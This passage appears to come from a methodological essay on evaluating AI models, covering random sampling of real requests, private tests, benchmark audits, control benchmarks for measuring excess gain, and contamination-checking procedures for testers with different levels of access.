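Testers can avoid this problem by starting from a use of the model instead of a benchmark. They define the use, such as answering the questions that customers send to a bank's assistant in a given month, then draw requests from it at random and have experts write answers or marking rules. This is the counterpart of Wadoux and colleagues' probability sample. Measuring an accuracy of around 80% to within 3 percentage points either way takes about 680 unrelated requests.

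Simple random sampling is inefficient for testing refusals. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 680 will probably contain none. The tester can sample more heavily from conversations that a classifier has flagged and give each of those a smaller weight, as ecologists do when some places are more likely to be sampled than others. But past requests can't represent attack methods that haven't been invented yet. To estimate how a model handles new methods, the tester needs entire types of attack that were absent from the training data.

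Companies that run popular assistants could draw a random sample from their users' requests, although this raises privacy questions. Outsiders mostly have to commission questions. OpenAI recommends privately written tests and cites its own GDPVal, in which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results. This guards against copying, but the tasks experts choose to write are not a random sample of what users ask.

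Private tests have practical weaknesses too. Testing a commercial model normally means sending the questions to the company that runs it, which can expose the questions. Balunovic and colleagues add that outsiders can't verify the results, that some organisers have given certain companies access, and that such tests are expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, needed a $500,000 prize fund.

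New tests also need checking before anyone relies on them. OpenAI audited the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement, only after scores on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 27% of the tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 34% broken. That many faulty tasks can lower a model's score on a new test and make it look as if the model had memorised the old one.

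### Control benchmarks

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that developers report a control benchmark, a second test of the same ability, next to each main one. The part of a gain that doesn't extend to the control is:

excess gain = (change in the main score) − (change in the control score)

When Olmo 3 trained on new stories made from MuSR's trees of facts, its score on unseen mysteries rose by 20.2 points and its control score by 1.0, an excess gain of 19.2 points. Combining the four standard errors gives an uncertainty of about 6 points, so the excess is unlikely to be due to chance. For MBPP, the main score rose by 7.2 points and the control score by 11.7, an excess of −4.5 with an uncertainty of about 7. This result shows no sign of a shallow gain, but a modest one is still possible.

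The comparison depends on the choice of control. If the control is too hard, scores on it stay flat whatever the model learns, as may have happened with True Detective. A control that tests a different skill has the same problem. Spiesberger and colleagues used ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, as the control for logic puzzles, but a model could become much better at logic puzzles without learning any science.

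A control can also be too similar to the main benchmark. MBPP and HumanEval both ask for short Python functions, so training on such exercises could raise both scores without helping with larger programs. The control may also be contaminated, and its score can then rise with the main one and hide the problem. A tester can reduce these risks by using two controls, one similar to the main benchmark and one less similar, and by choosing both before seeing any results.

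Controls also work for comparisons between models. HMMT served as a control for AIME, and the newly reported bugs served as a control for Chen and colleagues' disguise. If a new model beats its predecessor by 15 points on a famous benchmark and by 3 points on an obscure one of similar difficulty, the 3-point gain is probably closer to the improvement users will notice on unfamiliar problems.

### A procedure for each level of access

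All three procedures start with a written description of the target population, because every later choice depends on it.

A developer who controls training can do the following:

1. Record the source, template and parent of every item in the training and test data, including items that a model rewrote.
2. Reserve whole groups for testing before training starts. Use the groups that best resemble the new cases, such as a new supplier's prompts or a type of attack that the training data lacks.
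3. Search the remaining training data for duplicates of the reserved items with embeddings, have a model judge the closest matches, and delete the real duplicates.
4. Train the model. If the budget allows, train a second one with the same amount of data deleted at random, to see how much the loss of data matters.
5. Test with narrow groups held out and then with wider ones, until the score stops falling or the groups become less familiar than the real cases will be.
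6. Report the score for each width, the number of groups, and a clustered standard error.

With a finished model and a searchable corpus, the steps are different:

1. Collect a sample of real requests, or the nearest available substitute.
2. Measure the distance from each test question and each request to the nearest training item. State how much of the corpus the search covered.
3. Check a sample of close and distant pairs by hand, to make sure that the distance reflects shared solutions and not just shared topics.
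4. Plot accuracy against distance separately for easy, medium and hard questions, using human ratings of difficulty.
5. Weight the questions to match the distances of the real requests, and report the weighted score next to the ordinary one, with its effective sample size.
6. If many requests are farther from the corpus than any test question is, write new questions to fill the gap instead of increasing the weights.

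A tester who has only the finished model should rely on new questions:

1. Draw requests at random from the intended use if possible. Otherwise, commission questions from several unconnected writers, or take them from a contest or exam held after the model's cutoff.
2. Search the web for older versions of each question. Remove those with close matches if the purpose is to measure performance on unfamiliar problems, and keep them if the purpose is to predict performance in ordinary use.
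3. Have people attempt the questions, both to find faulty ones and to compare their difficulty with that of the public benchmark. An older model whose cutoff precedes both sets can serve as a second yardstick.
4. Run the test soon after writing it, under an agreement that the company won't keep the questions or train on them.
5. Compare the model's scores on the public benchmark, the new questions and a control benchmark, after allowing for difficulty.
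6. Treat the questions as used once the company has seen them, and write new ones for the next model.
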